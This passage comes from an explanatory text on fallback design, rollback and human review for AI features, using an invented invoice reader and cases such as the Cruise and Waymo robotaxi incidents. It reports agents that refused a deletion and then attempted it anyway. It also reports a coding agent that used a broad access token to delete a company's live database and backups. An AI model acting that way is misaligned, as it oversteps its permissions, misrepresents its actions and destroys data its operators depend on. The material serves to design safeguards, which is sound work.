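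A higher confidence cut-off can lower a group's accuracy. Suppose a model gets 40 of a group's 100 cases right, and a higher cut-off removes 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Accuracy drops from 40% to 33%, because only 20 of the remaining 60 answers are right. If the model had started with 80 right answers, removing 10 of each would raise accuracy from 80% to 87.5%. Jones and colleagues proved more generally that, for a common type of confidence distribution, a higher cut-off raises accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and lowers it for one that starts below.

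One of the tasks was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on the group of patients who have the fluid but no tube, who are also the most likely to need treatment. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would think the cut-off was working.

Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to minimise the error in whichever group was doing worst. Accuracy in the worst groups then improved as the models declined more cases. This remedy requires developers to know each training example's group, and they often don't. The experiments used much smaller models than today's, so the size of the effect may differ in current models, but the arithmetic applies to any model that performs poorly on one group.

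The study measured accuracy but not who has to wait. Suppose that 700 of the 2,000 invoices the reader holds back have unusual layouts, and that most of these come from small suppliers who write their own bills. Then 70% of the unusual invoices wait for a clerk, compared with 14% of the familiar ones. Even if the clerks correct every error, the small suppliers are paid later, and the delay probably hurts them most. Checking fewer of their invoices would speed up payment but let more mistakes through. A better remedy is to pay the clerks to check those invoices first, or to train the reader on more of them. The team will notice the imbalance only if it records coverage and waiting times separately for small and large suppliers.

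## Choosing what the feature does instead

When the invoice reader holds back an amount, it needs a *fallback*, which is whatever a system does in place of its normal behaviour. In the examples so far, the fallback has been to send the invoice to a clerk, but there are other options. A team has to choose a fallback before it can document how long the fallback takes to start, as Microsoft's old Standard required. The choice needs care because fallbacks fail too. In two well-documented robotaxi incidents, the cars' cautious response caused much of the trouble.

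### From a question to an undo

A team can rank fallbacks by how much of the job the feature still does. It can usually do the most by asking the user a question. If a clerk asks what the company owes Miller and there are two Millers, the feature can ask which one and then answer in full. This works when the user knows the missing fact and is there to supply it. The team also has to decide what happens when nobody replies, since an invoice may arrive at midnight, when no user is there to answer. Some replies make matters worse, as when the invoice reader emails a supplier to ask whether a total is right and a dishonest supplier confirms the inflated figure.

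A *partial answer* gives only the parts the feature is sure of. The reader could pass on the supplier and the due date but leave the amount blank, or the question-answering feature could add up 46 of a supplier's 48 invoices and list the two it couldn't read. The feature needs a separate confidence score for each part, and whatever receives the answer must accept gaps. A *hedged answer* gives every part with a warning, which is riskier because the warning is easy to lose. If the payments system accepts only numbers, "probably $1,250" arrives as $1,250. People also overlook warnings. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct policy in the same message as its wrong answer, and Moffatt still bought the tickets.

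The feature can also switch to a simpler method. The invoice team could write a rule that pays the amount on the company's own purchase order if the invoice shows the same amount, the warehouse has recorded the delivery and nobody has paid for the order yet. Suppose the rule can settle 60% of invoices and gets 0.8% of those wrong, mostly because the supplier deducted a credit further down the page. At $400 a mistake, the rule costs $3.20 per invoice on average, compared with $1 for the reader's high-confidence group and $4 for a clerk's check. The rule is a poor replacement for the reader on a normal day but good enough when the reader is out of service. The main danger is neglect, because a rule that nobody has run for a year may depend on an order format that the purchasing department has since changed.

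The feature can leave the decision to a person. This suits cases that need judgement, and it requires a reviewer who is free, can see the original document and has the authority to decide. It doesn't work if cases arrive faster than people can review them, however good the reviewers are.

Stopping makes sense when any further action could do harm and waiting would do little harm. With a language model, though, the team has to make sure the system really stops. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, asked agents built on seven older models to delete a patient's record "just for fun". In several cases the agent refused on ethical grounds, then read the patient database anyway and tried to run code that would remove the record. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found the same problem in a larger test of 2,304 prompts. In the worst case, models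 made an unsafe tool call on 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

An agent can write that it refuses a task and still carry on with it, so the team needs software outside the model that can block the agent's tool calls or withdraw its password. The team also needs a log, because if the agent stops after 30 of 80 payments, someone has to find out which 30 it made.

Undoing the action is the last option, because the feature has already done the wrong thing. It works when the system has kept the earlier state and nobody has acted on the mistake yet. The invoice team could hold each day's payments in a queue and send them to the bank at 4 pm. Until then, staff can withdraw a wrong payment in minutes. Afterwards, they have to ask the supplier to return the money, which won't work if the supplier is a fraudster.

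### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A *fail-safe* system responds to a failure by moving to a *safe state*, a condition it can enter and stay in without causing harm. The Swedish railways' signals worked this way, turning red when two programs disagreed. An aircraft in flight has no such state, so its designers have to make it *fail-operational*, meaning that it keeps flying safely after a part has failed.

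Many AI features fall between the two because their safe states are safe only for a limited time. Holding an invoice harms nobody at first. Suppose, though, that each invoice falls due ten working days after it arrives. With the reader out of service and three clerks checking a total of 240 invoices a day, the queue grows by 260 a day. An invoice that arrives at the end of the ninth day joins a queue of 2,340 and waits just under ten days. One that arrives a day later waits almost eleven and incurs a late fee. The record should therefore state that holding all payments is safe for about nine working days, after which it leads to late fees.

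### The Simplex architecture

A fail-operational system needs a backup, but a second copy of the same complicated software would have the same faults. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs a simple controller that engineers have verified with the complicated one. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation Sha supervised, described it as combining two algorithms so that the system "retains the safety of the first while gaining the features of the second".

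In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Engineers have proved that a slow method, bubble sort, is correct, but they can't prove it for a faster one. The fast program works on the list through a small verified component, which lets it rearrange items but not add, change or delete them. The component then checks that the result is in order, which takes far less work than sorting. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or runs out of time, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

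In a control system, software often can't tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check whether the simple controller could still keep the system stable afterwards, which is easier. The states in which it could are the system's *stability margin*. The system rejects any command that might take it outside this margin and accepts the rest, even though some may be wrong. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a second one based on control laws from the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the second one can handle.

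This works only if faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part runs in time, and it does its job despite every fault the designers have allowed for.

Engineers have extended the pattern to controllers that learn. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a learned controller with a monitor, a verified safe controller and a mechanism for switching between the two controllers. Tests before release supply the monitor's thresholds. But these are physical systems, whose speed and position software can measure. Open-ended text is much harder, as a comparison of four tasks shows:

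| Task | What software can check | Simple backup | Does the backup do the whole job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a list | The items are in order and none is missing | Bubble sort | Yes, but slowly |
| Flying an aircraft | The older controller could still take over | The older controller | Yes, with less refined control |
| Paying an invoice | The amount matches an order for goods that arrived | The purchase-order rule | For 60% of invoices |
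| Answering any question | Length and format, but not truth | A search that lists relevant documents | No |

No instrument measures how close a paragraph is to being false, and checking it can take as much knowledge as writing it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) adds that the possible failures of language-model agents are open-ended, so designers can't list them all in advance. That undermines Sha's third condition, which requires a list of faults. Yu and colleagues consider it an open question how to adapt such methods to language models.

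Simplex is more useful for an agent's actions than for its words. A payment command has an amount and a recipient, and ordinary software can block any payment above $10,000. It can't determine with the same certainty whether the company needed what it is paying for. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes a way of approving agents' changes to cloud systems, makes the same distinction. Its gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but confidence that a change makes sense is still probabilistic. For most agents, the only simple backup is to do nothing, so the design is fail-safe at best.

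### The Cruise crash: a fallback with the wrong picture

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing against the signal on the far side of the junction. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the next few seconds from two reports that Cruise had commissioned:

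| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph, and she ends up in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software wrongly registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her trapped underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and find the car already moving |
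| 5.8 | The car detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The car was pulling out of traffic to reach a *minimal risk condition*, the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, nothing guarantees that the risk is minimal. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a minor knock from the side, but it is one of the worst things a driver can do after running someone over.

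The choice between those responses depended on the same perception software that had already lost track of the pedestrian. The car last identified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the impact. Its body then blocked much of the laser sensors' view of her. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them. Investigators found no broken hardware or software, but the system was not designed to detect when its picture of the scene was wrong.

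A cruder signal, wheel slip, ended the manoeuvre. The wheel was slipping because her body resisted the car's movement, and the car slowed because it could no longer move accurately. It never detected that it had trapped someone. Without that signal, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. A fallback is safer when at least one signal that can interrupt it comes from outside the component that may have failed.

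Cruise filed a recall on 7 November 2023 for the software in 950 vehicles. According to *ODI Resume* (2025), a file from the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, the collision detection system could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise said the new software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had gone out of business.

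Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, and that it not move until it has located every pedestrian, including any under the car. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have favoured a quick exit because of earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis that blocked traffic. That criticism had a basis, because waiting for remote staff has dangers too.

### The San Francisco blackout: a fallback that every car needed at once

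On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The staff send advice for the car to act on rather than steering it themselves.

Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests for confirmation surged and created a backlog, and some cars held up traffic while they waited for an answer. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and the mayor said some had blocked emergency vehicles. The company suspended the service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

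Waymo gave no staffing figures, but an invented example shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose ten remote advisers each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. On a normal day they receive 100 an hour and answer almost at once. If a blackout raises that to 900, the queue grows by 300 an hour, and after one hour a new request waits 30 minutes. Each car's request is reasonable by itself, but the team that sized the fallback had assumed that cars would need help at different times, and a power cut affects them all at once.

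Smith, a law professor, suggests two complications in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in order of arrival may not free a car if the one in front is still waiting. And a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, has arguably failed to reach a minimal risk condition. Smith has been pressing the engineers who maintain the definition of that condition to add a minimum standard.

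Outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo mentions only the backlog in its account. A record should still cover both cases, because a car that gets no answer needs a different plan from one that gets a late answer.

Waymo's remedy was to give its cars more information about regional outages so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. It said it had introduced the confirmations early on out of caution and that they had worked in smaller outages. Fewer requests should shorten the queue. But the change also relaxes a safety check, and Waymo did not report how often a confirmation changed what a car did, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the check provided. A team in this position could also set a limit in advance, such as accepting no new rides once the average wait for advice passes two minutes.

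### Switching one feature off

Waymo used a blunter fallback in November 2026. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reported that Waymo stopped freeway rides the same day in all five areas where it offered them, including those outside California. It kept carrying passengers on city streets and testing, with trained staff at the wheel, on freeways the ban did not cover.

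The company had kept freeway driving separate from the rest of the service, so it could shut down that feature alone, which is an example of graceful degradation by feature. A team that can only switch off its whole product will hesitate longer before doing so.

The episode also shows why "time to invoke" needs a clear starting point. Waymo paused the rides within a day of the order, but that was six days after the first of the two incidents, and similar incidents had occurred on 18 May. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the regulator said the problem had persisted despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that this was the company's second halt to freeway rides in the state that year. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction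 zone and that no cars collided. Still, a record should state what evidence would justify switching the feature back on, or the team may have to switch it off again for the same reason.

### Undo and rollback for agents

An AI agent that acts through tools can do a lot of damage before anyone reads its output. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, ran into a problem with login details during a routine job in a test environment. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the company's live database. The backups were on the same volume and were deleted too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026).

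Railway, the company that hosted the data, already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion. But the agent sent its command directly to Railway's programming interface, which deleted volumes immediately. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab explained that the agent had found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's computer. The token gave the agent control over the whole account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access.

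Railway already knew about this gap. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee told them in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made through the website. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the PocketOS deletion to 24 April. If Railway had kept a failure record with an owner, the employee's reply might have led to a design change before this second loss.

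At first, PocketOS could restore only a three-month-old copy of its data. Its founder spent hours helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the outage at 30 hours. By 27 April, Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion, however it is requested, and delayed the deletion of backups too.

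The delay is the most valuable remedy because it makes a deletion *reversible*, whatever the agent's reason for it. A second remedy is the *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the system's state that staff can restore. If an agent saves one every 20 steps, a failure destroys about ten steps of work on average. But checkpoints have to be out of the agent's reach. Railway kept its backups on the volume they were meant to protect, which broke the first of Sha's conditions because one faulty command could destroy both.

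Someone also has to test that the copies work. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, alexeyondata describes how a coding agent deleted a course platform's database and its automatic backups in February 2026. The hosting company took 24 hours to restore them. The platform now builds a fresh database from its backup every night and runs a query on it.

Restoring a checkpoint does not undo actions that have already taken effect outside the system, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer. Agents should therefore leave these actions until last and take them only after a person confirms them. Pan and colleagues propose giving an agent an operating procedure like one a junior employee would get, which lists permitted tools, conditions for stopping or asking for help, and actions that need human confirmation. They add that the team must turn the procedure into permissions and checks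 that the agent can't waive.

Confirmation works only if the request tells the person what will happen. The PocketOS agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but if the agent did guess this, a request in its words would have said "delete test volume", and a busy engineer would have agreed. The software should write the request from its own records, for example "delete the live booking database, last used one minute ago". It should also ask rarely. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and five are irreversible, asking only about those five leaves people time to read each request.

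*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) argues that these limits should err on the side of blocking too much. Blocking a legitimate action does harm, but a person can review the decision and reverse it, whereas nobody can recall leaked data. This argument holds for deletions and payments, but not when stopping causes harm that can't be reversed, such as when a stationary robotaxi delays an ambulance.

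### What a recovery clause promises

The agent contracts that Bhardwaj and colleagues use allow for small lapses. *Hard* rules permit no violation at all, while an agent may break *soft* rules for a short time if it recovers. Let S(t) be the share of soft rules that the agent is following at step t. The recovery clause requires that

P(whenever S(t) falls below 1 − δ, it is back to at least 1 − δ within k steps) ≥ p

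Here δ is the tolerated shortfall, k is the number of steps allowed for recovery, and p is the required probability over a whole session. Suppose a payment agent has ten soft rules, such as attaching an order number to every payment, with δ = 0.1, k = 3 and p = 0.95. The agent can break one rule without consequence. If it breaks two at once, S falls to 0.8, and it has three steps to get back to 0.9. Up to 50 in 1,000 sessions could contain a longer lapse without breaching the clause.

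Unlike "the agent will recover promptly," such a clause is precise enough to test. But the same p applies to the hard rules, so at 0.95 the contract would allow a hard violation, such as deleting live data, in 50 out of 1,000 sessions. Permissions should make such actions impossible. The clause also counts steps instead of minutes, and PocketOS lost its database in a single step.

The record needs a separate time for undoing earlier mistakes, because an agent can return to compliance without repairing the damage. An agent that resumes attaching order numbers to payments after three steps has met the clause, even if nobody finds the payments it sent without them.

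An agent should not judge its own recovery. *Bounded Loops* (2026) argues for checking the finished work by means that the agent can't reach. A separate copy of the same model would be a weak judge because copies tend to fail together, so ordinary code is better where it can do the job. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), a monitor tracks duties such as sending a confirmation after each refund. At the end of the session, the monitor reminds the agent of any unfulfilled duties, and any that the agent still leaves undone count as failures.

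A system must keep its limits in place while it recovers from a violation. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* objects to contracts under which a system relaxes its own limits after a violation, because an attacker could provoke violations until the limits no longer stopped anything. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this by defining recovery as a series of corrective actions that leave the limits unchanged.

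### The invoice reader's fallback line

When the invoice reader goes out of service, one switch stops its payments and starts the purchase-order rule. About 63 invoices arrive each hour, and the rule settles about 38 of them, leaving 25 for the clerks. If three clerks need an hour to drop their other work, 25 invoices are waiting when they start. Together they can check 30 an hour, five more than reach them, so they clear the backlog in five hours.

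Over a full day, the rule pays 300 invoices and gets 2.4 wrong, which costs $960. The clerks check the other 200 for $800. The total of $1,760 is more than twice the usual $800 a day, but checking every invoice would cost $2,000 and need seven clerks. The clerks can keep up only while the rule pays at least 52% of invoices, because below that they receive more than 240 a day.

| Situation | What happens instead | Time to invoke | Limit |
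|---|---|---|---|
| The reader is unsure of one amount | The payment waits for a clerk | Under one second to hold the payment | 240 checks a day with three clerks |
| The reader is down, or its owner switches it off | The purchase-order rule pays what it can, and clerks check the rest | 5 minutes for the rule; 1 hour for three clerks | The rule must settle at least 52% of invoices |
| The rule is unavailable too | All payments wait, and clerks check those due soonest | 5 minutes to hold payments; 1 hour for three clerks | Late fees start with invoices that arrive on the tenth working day |
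| A wrong amount is already in the day's payment queue | Staff withdraw the payment | 15 minutes | Only before the queue goes to the bank at 4 pm |

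## Handing the decision to a person

In most rows of the invoice reader's fallback table, a clerk decides when the software can't. "Send it to a human" is the most common fallback in documents of this kind, often written without further detail. But people miss errors, take time to respond and can handle only so many cases, so a team should record the person's failure rate, response time and capacity, as it would for any other part of the system.

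### What a 30% miss rate costs

Suppose clerks miss 30% of the wrong amounts they check, instead of catching them all as in the earlier sums. The medium-confidence and low-confidence groups contain 180 wrong amounts, so the clerks miss 54, which cost $21,600. The other costs stay the same, so the monthly total rises from $16,000 to $37,600.

Each check is also worth less, because it prevents only 70% of the expected loss. If p is the chance of an error, a clerk should see the invoice when

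p × 0.7 × $400 > $4

which means when p is above about 1.4%, instead of the 1% that Chow's rule gave for perfect checkers.

| Confidence group | Chance of error | Cost if nobody checks | Cost if clerks check and miss 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.25% | $8,000 | $34,400 |
| Medium | 4% | $24,000 | $13,200 |
| Low | 24% | $48,000 | $16,400 |

The team should still check the same two groups, but it might check the low-confidence group twice. After the first check, 36 errors remain among that group's 500 invoices. A second check costs $2,000, which pays off if the second clerk finds more than five errors. In the medium group, a second check costs $6,000, and the clerk would have to find more than 15 of the 18 remaining errors. A clerk who misses 30% would find about 13, so a second check of that group isn't worth doing.

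### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automation can make people worse at this work. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Something is usually already wrong with the process by then, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average. But the operator has had little practice, manual skills fade without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. People who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, whereas someone who takes over in an emergency has to act on very little information.

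Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can reduce the need to watch, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't help much, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

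Much of this applies to the invoice clerks. They used to read 500 invoices a day, most of them easy. Now they see only the 100 or so that the reader flags as doubtful, so a clerk hired next year may never learn what a supplier's ordinary bill looks like. The clerks do have one advantage over a plant operator, which is that an invoice doesn't change while they study it.

Boredom is also less of a problem in their queue, where 9% of the amounts are wrong. It matters more when they recheck a random sample of high-confidence invoices, where only one in 400 is wrong. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the Harvard vision researcher Wolfe notes that people searching medical scans are more likely to miss a disease when it is rarer.

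Bainbridge also objected to graceful degradation in machines, because gradual decline is hard to monitor. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A team can follow her advice and still keep the important functions running if the system alerts users whenever it loses a function. For example, when the purchase-order rule replaces the invoice reader, every clerk's screen should show the change.

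### Following wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence. People may follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how wrong advice affected 27 radiologists. Each radiologist graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

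| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones, so part of the gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the figures don't apply directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

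*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. They read the same 60 cases twice, six weeks apart, once unaided and once with a commercial software product. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these cases slightly less closely when using it. On 14 healthy cases that the software had wrongly flagged, correct readings rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the software. The aided reading always came second, and the test contained many more software errors than a clinic would see.

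These radiologists missed 29% of those cancers without the software and 61% with it. The first figure is close to the invented one for the clerks. If the clerks missed 61% of the wrong amounts, the monthly total would be about $60,000. They would probably do better, because they know that the reader is unsure of every invoice in their queue, while the radiologists had no such warning about the missed cancers.

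Chatbots can mislead people in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. All of the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, but it didn't fully protect them from the errors. The trial had no untrained group to show how much the course helped.

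Wrong AI advice can do more harm when the person deciding is in a hurry. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and later with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct estimate about 7% of the time. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

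People can still do better with AI than without it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI's answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But an average like this can hide a high miss rate on the AI's errors, and a failure record needs to include that rate.

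### Reviewing code and agents' work

Programmers have similar trouble when nothing looks wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, defective but able to pass the automatic checks, or defective in a way that made the checks fail. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent ones, while remaining highly confident. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that some professional developers treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. A reviewer who has nothing independent to check against, such as the purchase order, is therefore unreliable at catching silent failures.

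A better display may not solve this. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a screen that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions a web agent had made. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason to count the errors reviewers miss rather than ask them how well the review went.

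Reviewers can also have too much to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that set out to double its output with AI. The number of code changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, although many defects never lead to a reversal. The paper advises companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review.

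Another AI in the person's place would miss some concerns that a person would raise. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the instruction files that guide coding agents. In 109 of 139 cases where people and AI reviewed the same AI-written file, people raised a concern that the AI had missed. In a separate test, the best of three AI reviewers reproduced only 3.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. People were much more likely than AI to point out that something was missing, which is hard to check automatically.

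### How long a person takes

Some cars drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, then ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 papers on these requests. One large analysis in the review found an average response time of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual experiments ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These averages don't show how long the slowest drivers take. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports that drivers in one study of non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

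Drivers also need time to understand the situation after they respond. In the studies Liang and colleagues compared, drivers responded in 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended warning times left them another 6 seconds. But if a request comes very early, drivers may take it for a false alarm.

Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 takeovers on real roads in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the driver took over than in the five seconds before. That is partly because the gap was already shrinking, but it shows that a hand-over doesn't end the danger. A record should therefore give the time until someone solves the problem, rather than until someone opens the case.

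The documentation should also state how long slow cases take. Suppose clerks settle a doubtful invoice in two hours on average, but one in 20 takes three days because the purchasing department has to answer a question. If early-payment discounts expire after two days, the company loses the discount on 100 of the month's 2,000 doubtful invoices, even though the average time is well within the limit.

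### How the feature words its doubt

The way a feature expresses uncertainty affects what people do with its answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. The impersonal "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects, which could have been due to chance. People still relied on some wrong answers even with the first-person wording.

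Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers with different openings:

| Opening of the answer | Share of people who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |

People relied on the plain "I would answer it's" more than on "I'm pretty sure it's", so a feature that doesn't state its uncertainty may appear fairly confident. A team should choose a few fixed phrases, tie each one to a measured error rate, and test how users react. If the language model generates the wording instead, "pretty sure" and "quite sure" may reflect the same level of confidence.

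A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), gave 72 physicians chatbot advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Three other language models produced the ratings, so each case needs three extra model runs, and an error that all the models share could still get a green light.

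The physicians' traffic light could differ from case to case, an advantage that is lost when every case carries a warning. If the invoice reader marked all 10,000 amounts "please verify", only one marked amount in 50 would be wrong, and a clerk would not know which to check first. If it marked only the low-confidence group, about one in four marked amounts would be wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid. Warnings also take time to read. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in the breast-screening experiment, cases with no prompts took a median of 25 seconds and cases with four or more took 34.

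### Measures that help, and what they cost

The simplest measure is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool*, which summarises earlier research, reports that this reduces over-reliance. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, says it takes the fewest resources of any available protection. But it is far from complete protection. The physicians in Chanda's study all answered first, yet when the AI was wrong but seemed to have a supporting citation, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with two of 25 when it had no such citation.

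For the invoice reader, the clerk could type the amount from the original before the screen shows the reader's figure. If this step adds $1 to each check, it costs $2,000 a month and pays off if it catches more than five of the 54 errors that clerks now miss. If the clerk changes the typed amount after seeing the reader's figure, the software can also send the case to a second person.

Explanations are less dependable. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Highlighting the place on the page where the reader found the amount makes a misread digit easy to spot. But if the reader has taken the pre-tax subtotal, the clerk sees the wrong line highlighted, with a number that matches the reader's answer, so the screen should also show the whole page.

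Explicitly asking a person to confirm rare, irreversible actions can help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising web agents often passively accepted the agents' actions, but they almost always examined an action when the system explicitly asked them to confirm it. Supervision also narrowed their attention to the agent's chosen path, making them less aware of manipulative designs elsewhere on the page.

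A team can also insert known errors into the queue. This makes errors less rare, which should help clerks stay alert, and lets the team measure how many they miss. The evidence that it improves alertness is indirect and comes mainly from findings that people overlook rare targets. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling clerks that some errors are tests, and revealing each one afterwards, should reduce that risk.

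Checking 100 planted errors costs only $400, but the software must remove all of them before payment. A smaller test would be hard to interpret. If clerks miss six of 20 planted errors, the true miss rate could be from about 12% to 54%, compared with about 21% to 40% if they miss 30 of 100.

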